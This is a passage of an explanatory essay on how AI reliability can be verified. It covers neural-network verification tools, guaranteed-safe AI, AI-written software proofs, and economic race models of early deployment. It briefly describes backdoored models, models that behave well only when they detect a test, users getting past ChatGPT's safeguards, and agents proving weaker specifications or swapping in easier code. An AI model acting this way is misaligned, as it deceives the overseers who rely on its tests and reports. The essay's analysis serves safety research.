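A shop can make up for some of this. It knows how many requests its agent handles, the equivalent of the mileage that most driverless-car companies don't publish. Its staff could also check a random sample of the agent's decisions, including those that nobody complained about, to get an unbiased estimate of how often it makes ordinary mistakes. But a single shop would rarely handle enough requests to measure a rate of bank-detail leaks as low as one in a million. The shop and the developer's other customers might handle enough between them, if they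 counted failures in the same way and shared the results.

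## What formal proof can and cannot guarantee

Shops could pool their records to measure how often an agent leaks bank details, but only after some customers' details had leaked. A proof can be ready before the first customer uses the agent, and it can cover inputs that no test has tried. That makes it attractive for rare failures that give no warning, such as the wrong answers Intel's Pentium chip gave to certain divisions in the 1990s. *An AI Odyssey, Part 1* uses that bug to illustrate why computing sometimes needs provable correctness.

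A formal proof guarantees only the stated property, and only for the object as described. With AI, that object can be the neural network itself, the network together with its surroundings, or a piece of work it has produced. Formal proof has progressed much further in verifying such work than in verifying the network.

### Bounds and cases

One common unit in neural networks is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. For example, ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Consider a tiny network with two such units, which takes a number x between −1 and 1 and computes

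y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The output is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. Testing a few thousand values of x would suggest this but not prove it.

Verification tools start with bound propagation, which works out the range of each unit's output from the range of its input. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x. Each ReLU therefore outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the two outputs add up to at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because the calculation ignores that both units depend on the same x and can't both be large at once.

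Splitting the problem into cases recovers this information. If x is zero or more, the second unit gives 0 and the first gives at most 1. If x is negative, the first gives 0 and the second gives at most 1. These cases cover every possible x, so the output is always at most 1.

Better tools need fewer cases because their bounds are lines instead of single numbers. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two lines add up to 1, so the sum of the two units is at most 1, which proves the property without splitting. But lines can also be too loose. For example, ReLU(2x) − 2ReLU(x) is always zero, yet the best straight-line bounds on the two units prove only that it is at most 1. Splitting on the sign of x gives the exact answer again.

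Each unit whose input could be positive or negative doubles the number of possible cases. Ten such units give 1,024 cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification tools use branch and bound to avoid checking every case separately. They calculate bounds for a group of cases, drop the group if the bounds prove the property, and split it if they don't. Limiting the network's inputs to a narrow range also reduces the number of cases, because the input to most units then stays on one side of zero.

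This works much better on some networks than on others. Deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property of this kind is NP-complete. Running the network on an input that causes a violation easily confirms it. But no known method always finds such an input, when one exists, in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, though nobody has proved that such a method is impossible.

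### What verification tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the latest annual contest between these tools. Thirteen tools competed on 3,618 problems covering a wide range of networks. Each problem consisted of a network and a property to prove or refute within a time limit.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs | Problems |
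|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC | Stability of a controller | 275 | 6 | 80 |
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Detecting aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| ViT | Recognizing images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| cGAN | Generating images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 |

VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition. Llama-3.1-8B, which counts as a small language model, has about 58 times as many parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and runs on graphics processors to check more cases.

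Besides the size of the network, the choice of property limits what a proof can guarantee. For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness. A verification tool takes one picture, allows every pixel to change by up to some small amount, and tries to prove that the network gives all the resulting pictures the same label. This covers far more pictures than anyone could test, but they are all near-copies of the first one, and the proof doesn't extend to the next photograph the camera takes. Robustness also doesn't mean that the label is right, since a network that labeled every stop sign as a speed limit sign would still be robust on pictures of stop signs.

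The ACAS Xu networks allow stronger claims. They have only five inputs, all physical quantities such as distance and speed, so a property can cover every encounter within a stated range. This is close to what an aircraft certifier would want, but the networks are tiny.

A shop would want a proof that no wording of a request can make its AI agent issue a wrong refund. Someone would first have to describe the relevant wordings mathematically. A harmless change to a picture can reasonably be described as a small change in every pixel, but sentences have no such measure. "Refund it" and "don't refund it" differ by one word and mean the opposite, while "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" share only the word "my" and mean the same. Even a much faster proof tool would therefore have no suitable property to prove.

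A property that these tools prove can still fail to hold in the real network. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round, so the real network can behave differently from the one in the proof when its output is very close to the limit. The tools can also have bugs, and the organizers generally don't know the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to provide an input that causes it, and the organizers run the network on that input. A tool that reports that a property holds doesn't have to provide comparable evidence, so its mistake is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. To deter wrong answers, the organizers deduct 150 points for each one, as many as 15 right answers earn.

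That asymmetry matters for Vibecheck, the tool that came second. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it with Claude Code in two months. Anyone who accepts its result that a property holds is relying on a program that an AI system largely wrote.

### Proving that a system is safe in its world

A proof about a network alone can't show that a car will keep a safe distance, because that also depends on the brakes, the road and the car in front. Some of the tools in the competition can analyse a network together with equations for the machine it controls. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending this idea to AI in general, including systems far more capable than today's.

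The proposal has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes, and outsiders can audit this certificate.

For the refund agent, the world model might consist of the shop's database and the payment company's possible responses. The specification might be that no customer gets back more than they paid. The verifier would have to prove that no sequence of actions open to the agent breaks this rule. If a gate written in ordinary code limits what the agent can do, the verifier could prove this without analysing the language model. Such a proof would qualify because Dalrymple and colleagues apply the guarantee to the whole system, including the hardware and software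 around the AI.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification for every input. A weaker one is a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. Where neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an estimate of that limit, provided it converges on the right value as the verifier uses more computing power.

Advocates of formal proof argue that tests alone can't give enough confidence in dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor in a model, which is a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. It is practically impossible to detect without knowing the trigger. Advocates cite bridges as a precedent, since about 25 percent of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later helped to bring that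 below 0.4 percent.

### Whether the world model can be right

Critics of the proposal think the world model and the specification are harder to produce than the proof. Overpayment is simple to define because it depends on two numbers in a database. If the specification instead required that the agent never harm a customer, the world model would have to include customers' finances, because a wrongly refused refund might leave someone unable to pay their rent. The specification would also have to determine how much of the resulting trouble the shop had caused.

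The chance that the model is wrong also limits what a proof can guarantee. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of harm is below one in a billion in the modelled world, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model leaves out something important. If nobody knows what happens in that case, the overall probability of harm could be as high as about 1 percent. A stronger proof about the same model would barely lower that figure, because almost all of it comes from doubt about the model. For example, on the one day in 1,000 when the payment company changes its codes, the agent would get refunds wrong even though the proof, which assumed the old codes, would still be logically valid.

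Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to define formally. They suggest defining harm separately for each setting where that is possible, or using several specifications at once. They also want the world model to err on the side of caution. For instance, the shop's model could assume that the payment company might return any code. A new code then couldn't invalidate the proof. But the agent would have to stop and ask a person whenever it saw a code it couldn't interpret, so a more cautious model would let it do less without help.

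Proponents of formal proof can also reply that tests depend on assumptions about the world too. For example, if other drivers get used to driverless cars and become more aggressive around them, earlier test results will no longer hold. In a proof, such assumptions are at least written down, so a critic can find the one that is wrong.

That is a good reply for systems with clear limits. Engineers can describe the surroundings of a refund gate, a reactor controller or a bridge. The bridge builders could also use the theory of mechanics to predict how loaded steel behaves. Nobody has a comparable theory of how people will respond to advice. A general-purpose assistant can also affect anything its users do with its answers, so there is no natural limit to what its world model must include.

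The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, set up the Safeguarded AI research programme to develop this approach. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities by AI safety researchers from many countries, concluded that such techniques can't yet give strong assurance about the most capable systems. The network sizes in the 2026 competition are consistent with that conclusion.

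### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Software is far easier to describe than the world, and AI systems now write much of it. They have also become good at proving its properties. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of varied inputs to try to make it crash. Each test enters the library at a particular point, and the proofs cover 239 of these entry points. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a general statement that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input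 under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never test them all. Claude wrote the proofs, and a proof checker called Rocq confirmed them. The work took a few weeks.

The Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a serious memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude had to change the code, the proof applies to the repaired version.

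The guarantee applies only to programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor that few phones or servers use. According to OpenNET, it doesn't cover problems caused by several threads running at once, by code that a program loads as it runs, or by faulty hardware. It also covers only the chosen entry points, so the libraries may have other bugs.

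A program that never crashes may still give wrong answers. A compression library that turned every file into an empty one would satisfy the no-crash property, unless the original fuzz test checked for that. In one case the project went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression library, conforms to the published standard for its data format.

Google DeepMind has proved more demanding properties of a single program. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe AI agents that proved key security properties of the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app. One is forward secrecy, which means a thief who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code for the kind of processor found in most phones.

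Formal verification used to take too much labor for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a verified compiler, which took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), AI agents wrote 125,000 lines to prove about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic code. AI proofs tend to be longer than human ones, so comparing line counts exaggerates the gain, but the researchers estimate that each of the hardest proofs would have taken a person hours. Whether faster proof writing lets verification keep up with deployment depends on how fast companies deploy.

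### Why nobody has to trust the author

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some effort. If someone suggests 89 and 97, a single multiplication confirms the answer, whether or not that person is trustworthy.

The core of a proof checker, called the kernel, is a fairly small program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. If any step doesn't, the kernel rejects the proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* compares this to checking a sum on a calculator. Without a machine-checkable version, mathematicians can need months or even years to understand a new proof well enough to be sure of it.

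This means the AI doesn't have to be reliable on every attempt. Suppose a model proves a theorem in only one attempt out of ten. After 50 independent attempts, it has a 99.5 percent chance of having succeeded at least once, and the kernel will have rejected all the failures. The relevant measure is therefore pass@k, where one success is enough, rather than the pass^k that the refund agent needed.

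Proof checking also avoids the problem of models that behave well only when they detect a test. Such models can mislead testers, who use a sample of a model's behaviour to predict what it will do later. A proof checker doesn't rely on that prediction because it examines the actual output that someone will use.

Weaker checks don't have these advantages to the same degree. If a set of ordinary software tests wrongly accepts one bad program in 1,000, a model that submits 1,000 different bad programs has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* examines real bugs that a formal specification could distinguish from the corrected code but the projects' own tests could not. But for some programs that pass their tests, nobody can prove whether they are correct or incorrect within the time and money available.

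A formal proof still requires trust in the kernel, the description of the processor and the statement of the theorem. For Signal, the 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that Chaudhuri and colleagues have to take on trust. Nobody needs to read the proof, but a mistake in those 26,000 lines could make it worthless.

A version of zlib written in the proof language Lean shows where bugs can remain in software that has been proved correct. *Who watches the watchers* describes how ten AI agents built it and proved it correct. A tester then used Claude to help look for faults and ran the program 105 million times. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports no memory errors in the application's own code, but two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. One of them was in the runtime, the supporting software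 that every Lean program uses. This is a very good result for the proofs, but an attacker could exploit a bug in the runtime just as well as one in the application.

### When AI also writes the specification

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the stated theorem, but it can't check that the theorem is the one people wanted. For the refund gate, a model asked to prove that no refund exceeds the price might instead prove that no refund exceeds the price plus shipping. The proof would be valid, but the shop would lose money by refunding shipping costs.

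Researchers face this risk whenever they let an AI system write specifications as well as proofs. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, a system that verified a cryptographic library that Signal uses. The paper warns that the checker's approval doesn't by itself show that the agent kept to the intended claim. CryptoProver reduces the danger by fixing the top-level statements in advance, so the agent writes only the proofs and the intermediate specifications. If one of those specifications is wrong, the agent should be unable to prove the top-level statement from it.

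An agent that writes its own program can choose one that is easier to verify. *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can build whole collections of verified software. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 met all 109 specifications when it could write its own code, but only 81 when it had to work with human-written code. The strongest agents replaced algorithms that are hard to reason about with easier ones. For instance, some used Lean's standard sorting function, which comes with ready-made proofs.

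Such a swap isn't necessarily cheating, and a human engineer might well do the same. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that correct code can be very hard to prove anything about just because it works through a list in an inconvenient direction. But a specification that covers only the right answer permits a program that takes a thousand times as long to find it, so the specification has to include speed if speed matters.

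Even measuring how well AI writes specifications is hard. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* reports that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8 percent of the problems in a benchmark of small programs. On the problems without known errors, the benchmark's automatic scoring accepted 81.3 percent. Many of the disputed specifications may be valid, but someone has to read them to check.

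Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing what to prove. In one case they discuss, the head of Claude Code had a model formalize some of Anthropic's software, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish whether the code is correct. Their company sells formal verification, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but CryptoProver and *Vero* independently support it.

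One way to check a specification is to compare it with something people already trust. In the project with Theorem, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and a proof that it follows Python's rules. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95 percent of the time, and the differences were known special cases. The proof depended on a statement of Python's rules, and ordinary testing provided much of the evidence that the statement was right.

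### Work that no program can check

Many tasks have no specification that a program could use, often because people know the rule but nobody has written it down. For example, a shop's website might let a customer return the same jacket twice. A proof that the site never crashes would still hold, but any employee would recognize the second refund as a mistake. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls faults like this logic bugs and explains that they rarely cause the kinds of failure automated tools detect. Once someone notices the missing rule, a programmer can state it and prove that the website obeys it, but noticing it in advance is difficult.

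Other tasks depend on facts that the computer doesn't have. A gate can check that a refund is within the return window and goes to the right card. But if the customer says a tablet arrived with a cracked screen, no proof about the shop's records can establish whether it did. The gate could require a photograph, but then someone or something has to judge the photograph, and the shop would again have to rely on an estimated error rate.

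Formal proof cannot guarantee work whose quality is a matter of judgement or becomes clear only later, such as legal advice, a business plan or a patient's treatment. Much of the most valuable work that companies want from AI is of this kind. A company could ask a second model to assess it, but that model also makes mistakes, often the same ones as the first. Even in software, a proof can show that code meets its specification but not that customers will want the product.

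A large task may still contain parts that a program can check. A model that prepares a company's accounts makes many judgements about how to classify expenses, but ordinary code can confirm that the totals add up and that every payment matches a bank record. These checks rule out some kinds of error and leave human reviewers with less to check.

### Combining proof with tests

Tests can cover inputs that a proof does not. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor. An automated prover can establish in one step that the monitor behaves correctly for all inputs below 50, which make up 99.43 percent of the inputs it receives. Above 50, the program contains a condition that the prover can't analyse, so that region needs tests. Only about one in 176 random tests of the whole program would land there, so Ray and Thakkar generate inputs directly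 within the region.

The saving is greatest for very low failure rates. Let w be the share of uses that the proof doesn't cover, and let p be the failure rate within that share. Since nothing fails in the part that the proof covers, the overall failure rate is w × p. To show that it is below some limit τ, the tests need only show that p is below τ/w. By the 3/p rule, that takes

n = 3w / τ

tests without a failure, for 95 percent confidence. Without a proof, w is 1, and a limit of one in a billion requires 3 billion tests.

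| Share of uses without a proof | Failure-free tests for one in a billion |
|---|---|
| All | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | None |

No tests are necessary in the last row because the overall failure rate would be within the limit even if every use without a proof failed.

A proof that covered all but one in 1,000 of the refund agent's uses would cut the cost of testing from $300 million to $300,000, at the prices assumed earlier.

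Ray and Thakkar calculated these savings on paper, and their experiments were much smaller. They tested their tool on 126 short programs from a standard collection, and assumed a distribution of inputs because the collection doesn't provide one. The tool determined the failure rate exactly for 59 programs. Overall it did about as well as plain sampling, giving a wider range on 62 programs and a narrower one on 64. It did better when the event in question was rare. In one such case it needed about 520 runs to determine whether a program met a strict limit, while plain sampling was still inconclusive after 200,000. Plain sampling was more efficient when failures affected more than about 1 percent of inputs.

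The tool handles only programs that calculate with whole numbers and always give the same output for the same input. A language model is far outside that range. A shop could still apply the arithmetic if ordinary code handled 999 requests in 1,000, for example through a standard returns form, and passed only the remaining one to the model. Ordinary code would also have to route the requests, because a proof about the form would be of little use if the model controlled when the form was used.

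The share of requests that goes to the model also has to stay small. Suppose 3 million tests show that the model fails on fewer than one in a million of the requests it receives. If it receives one request in 1,000, the overall failure rate is below one in a billion. If a holiday promotion raises its share to one in 100, the same tests show only that the overall rate is below one in 100 million. Ray and Thakkar assume that the frequency of each input is known exactly, and leave uncertain frequencies to later work.

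The proof has to be equally dependable in practice. Its assumptions might fail on one request in 100 million, perhaps because of a hardware fault or an unexpected code from the payment company. If each of those requests goes wrong, the form alone will have a failure rate ten times the limit of one in a billion.

The 3 million test requests may be the hardest part to get. They have to resemble the unusual requests that the form can't handle, and the shop would see that many real ones only after 3 billion customers had written in. The shop would have to simulate most of them, and simulations are most likely to be wrong about unusual requests.

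## The argument that economic pressure will bring deployment first

A shop that can't find 3 million realistic test requests still has to decide whether to switch its agent on. If a rival's agent already handles refunds at a tenth of the cost, every month of testing loses the shop money. According to one common argument, most companies in this position will release first:

1. High-stakes uses of AI call for verified reliability.
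2. Present methods can't supply it for advanced AI.
3. Those methods won't mature before release becomes profitable.
4. Companies that wait will lose to companies that don't.
5. Companies will therefore put advanced AI to high-stakes use without verified reliability.

The prediction rests on premises 2 to 4. Few people dispute the first premise, which explains why the prediction is worrying. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in the blog post *New Paper* that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need to succeed between 99.9 and 99.999 percent of the time before it no longer mattered how it failed. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that level.

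Premise 2 is true of some claims and false of others. Testing takes few resources when a program can grade the work, as it can for refunds. The premise is much stronger when people have to judge the work, or when the limit on failures is as strict as in aviation. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) quotes a US National Academies report that calls the gap between 95 and 99.99999999 percent "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

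### Who has made the argument

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give the fullest economic version of this argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows. The cost of verifying the result depends on experts' wages and on how long mistakes take to show, so it falls much more slowly. They suggest that chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first because a person can check the results in seconds.

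As agents take on longer tasks, more work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues call this the runaway risk zone, and a company that doesn't pay for its failures has little reason to avoid it. Their two precedents are the complex debt securities that financial engineers sold before the 2008 crash and thalidomide, which chemists made before biologists could verify its long-term effects.

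Their model also predicts a shortage of people who can check AI. Junior employees learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it, so companies that automate those parts train fewer future experts. When experts correct an agent, they produce training data that helps automate their own jobs. Both effects are plausible, but they come from a theoretical model and their size is unknown.

Other writers put more weight on falling standards. In *Performance (Not) Guaranteed*, Carchidi argues that AI companies have lowered their standards for release since 2012, and faster since 2022, because they value new capabilities over guaranteed performance. Carchidi's later report cites the defence analyst Mary Cummings, who compares generative AI with drones. Drones went through 30 years of military research and development. Cummings thinks generative AI reached the market after largely skipping levels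 4 to 6 of the US Defense Department's nine-level scale of technology readiness, which cover testing in increasingly realistic conditions.

The argument is also common within the industry. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports that critics believe the trillions of dollars at stake will always outweigh the case for slowing down.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies have each built a new agent and must either test it first or release it now. If both test, each earns 5. If only one tests, it earns 1 and its rival earns 8. If both release without testing, each earns 4. Releasing without testing also costs a company d, its expected liability for the agent's failures. The table shows what one company earns.

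| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Test first | 5 | 1 |
| Release now | 8 − d | 4 − d |

If its rival tests, a company does better by releasing when 8 − d is more than 5. If its rival releases, it does better by releasing when 4 − d is more than 1. Both conditions hold only when d is below 3, so whatever its rival does, each company does better by releasing when d is below 3 and by testing when d is above 3.

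If d is 2, both companies release and earn 2 each, although they would earn 5 each if both tested. Neither gains by testing alone, because a company that tests while its rival releases earns only 1. If d is 4, both companies test.

Premise 4 therefore depends on d, which is the expected harm multiplied by the share the company has to pay for. If the expected harm is 10 and the company pays for a fifth of it, d is 2 and the company releases. If it pays for two-fifths, d is 4 and it tests.

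The game changes if a failure hurts both companies, whichever of them caused it. For example, a serious accident might lead a government to close the whole industry. Suppose this risk lowers each company's payoff by 5 if either of them releases, and there is no other liability. A company whose rival tests should also test, because it would earn 8 − 5 = 3 by releasing and 5 by testing. A company whose rival releases bears the shared loss either way, so it should also release, ending up with 4 − 5 = −1 rather than 1 − 5 = −4. Each company should therefore do what it expects the other to do, and if each expects the other to release, both will release at a loss.

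*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar result in a more detailed model. It uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which competition drives companies to deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. The region disappears if companies face enough private liability. In the game above, a liability of more than 3 on top of the shared cost would make testing the better choice in every case.

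### What race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams and an e of 1 makes a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

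Suppose there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (en),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one-half, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five teams choose one-fifth, which gives an 80 percent chance. If enmity between the two teams falls to 0.5, they choose full safety and the risk disappears.

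This race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. It is 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead.

In this model, the teams choose once and can't react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that keep advancing their technology until they decide to stop for good. A disaster would end both companies' profits. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at or before the point where the extra profit from going further alone no longer justifies the extra risk. A company can safely stop there because its rival will see it and stop too. If the news travels slowly enough, both may race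 until disaster strikes. In one version of the model, they certainly will if each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop.

Knowing what rivals are doing can therefore make a race safer, even though knowing how capable they are can make it more dangerous. The number of rivals also matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry spends more of its resources on speed. These models show how companies could end up racing against their own interests, but they can't establish whether AI companies actually face payoffs like these.

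### Why evidence comes faster after release

Early release is also attractive because it produces evidence. Suppose an agent answers legal questions and an expert needs an hour to grade each answer. By the 3/p rule, the company needs 3 million answers without a serious error to rule out an error rate of one in a million. Grading them would take 3 million hours, or 1,500 person-years, and cost $300 million at $100 an hour. A popular service that answers 10 million questions a day would produce 3 million answers in about seven hours, and its customers would pay for them.

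If the true error rate were one in a million, that service would make about ten serious errors a day. A staff of 1,500 graders would need a year to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

The comparison makes early release look better than it is, because nobody grades most of the answers customers receive. A client may not discover bad legal advice for years, and may never connect the resulting loss with the agent. The company quickly collects many answers and some complaints about obvious mistakes, but it would still need the graders to measure the rate of hidden errors.

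The company could instead use a second model to grade the answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes such graders as cheap and easy to scale, but prone to systematic errors, such as favouring an answer because of its position in a list. The company can correct for them by having people grade a sample. However, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a result that when the grader is only as accurate as the model it grades, this correction at most halves the number of human grades needed. That would still leave 750 person-years of work. This limit matters most for the best new models, since there may be no better model to grade them.

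Extra graders can't help when it takes years to see how good the work was. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the cost of verification rises with this delay, which makes fields such as corporate strategy and venture capital extremely expensive to audit. Meanwhile, an agent can do well on short-term measures that look like success.

### Buyers who refuse unreliable systems

A company gains from an early release only if customers want the product. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that organizations in safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly because they can't anticipate everything that might go wrong with a complex model. They examined about 50 uses of software to predict individuals' behavior, such as assessing criminal or insurance risk. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques, although far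 more powerful methods existed.

More recent evidence points the same way. Carchidi's 2026 report finds that language models are largely absent from safety-critical work. Tian, in *A Data-Driven Explanation*, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that agent deployment was still in single digits in almost all business functions. Coding agents were the exception, perhaps because programmers can check code by running it.

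If customers bought only tested agents, an untested release would earn nothing, and both companies in the game would test even if d were zero. Narayanan and Kapoor think something like this happened with driverless cars, where Waymo was cautious and outlasted more aggressive rivals. That case is direct evidence against premise 4.

But buyers can refuse unreliable systems only if they can recognize them. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of a sepsis prediction tool, sold by the medical software company Epic, shows how hard this can be. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected sepsis. Hospitals used the tool even though they are among the cautious buyers the objection relies on.

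Buyers of agents face similar problems. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that common product metrics reward agents for finishing tasks and penalize them for stopping to ask questions. In three prominent failures it discusses, internal assessments had found the agent capable before deployment. Rabanser and colleagues warn that people could use good reliability scores to justify premature deployment. If buyers can't distinguish verified agents from unverified ones, they won't pay extra for verification, and Catalini and colleagues expect cheap, unaudited agents to crowd out audited ones.

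People can also use a general-purpose model for high-stakes work without any institution deciding to buy it. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by September 2025, according to Carchidi, despite its well-known errors. Any of them could ask it about the dose of a medicine. Premises 3 and 4 are therefore weak for aircraft and reactors, where specialist buyers and regulators demand evidence, but much stronger for informal use by the public.

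### Liability and insurance

Governments can also raise d. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries where companies once competed by neglecting safety, including garment-making, meatpacking, steamboats and mining. They argue that such races end when regulation makes companies bear the cost of accidents. Catalini and colleagues expect a similar change in AI if failures become expensive for the companies responsible. Sellers would then compete on their ability to insure an agent's work, and good evidence of reliability would make that insurance cheaper to provide.

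Competition can encourage investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the chatbot gives bad advice, the agencies bear the cost. Competition generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it win business from rivals. The supplier may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of a safer language model. The analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes.

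Liability is a weaker deterrent for catastrophes because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but a company worth $100 billion has an expected liability of at most $1 billion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests that liability could deter companies even from risking an existential disaster. That would require companies to fear a penalty even though there might be nobody left to enforce it.

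Insuring an AI agent still requires evidence of its reliability. As Catalini and colleagues point out, an insurer can profitably take on a risk only if it can check the agent's work cheaply. When a new agent's worst failures are very rare, the insurer has the same testing problem as the developer.

Companies may also give less weight to later losses than to early profits. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which a company moves forward 1.5 steps per round if it develops unsafely and one step if it develops safely. Unsafe development also pays more in every round, but its risk builds up unseen until the end, when the company may lose everything it has earned. Harm from social media has also been slow to affect the companies responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast social media with transport, where people can usually trace an accident to a product.

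Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about races between countries, because a country that deploys unsafe AI suffers most of the accidents itself. They compare AI with nuclear power, which never led to an arms race as nuclear weapons did. Catalini and colleagues disagree because they think governments will fear falling behind a rival more than losing control of their own systems, since falling behind seems the more immediate danger. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is reasonable for ordinary accidents, but they exclude military AI, where the pressure to keep up is probably greatest.

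### Whether verification can catch up

AI can speed up verification as well as development. Models already simulate customers, grade answers and write proofs about software. Catalini and colleagues suggest using AI to help human experts check more work, and to train new experts through simulated practice. Pan and colleagues think established reliability engineering is a usable foundation for AI, but they urgently call for new measurements because the systems change so fast.

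Verification can catch up with development only if it speeds up more than development does. Suppose that testing a model takes ten months and a successor appears every five. If AI makes both processes five times as fast, testing takes two months and a successor appears every month, so the tests still finish after the model has been replaced.

That is most likely where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with proofs. It is less likely where a second model may make the same mistakes as the first, or where the result takes years to arrive. So premise 3 is doubtful for much software but plausible for legal advice and business strategy.

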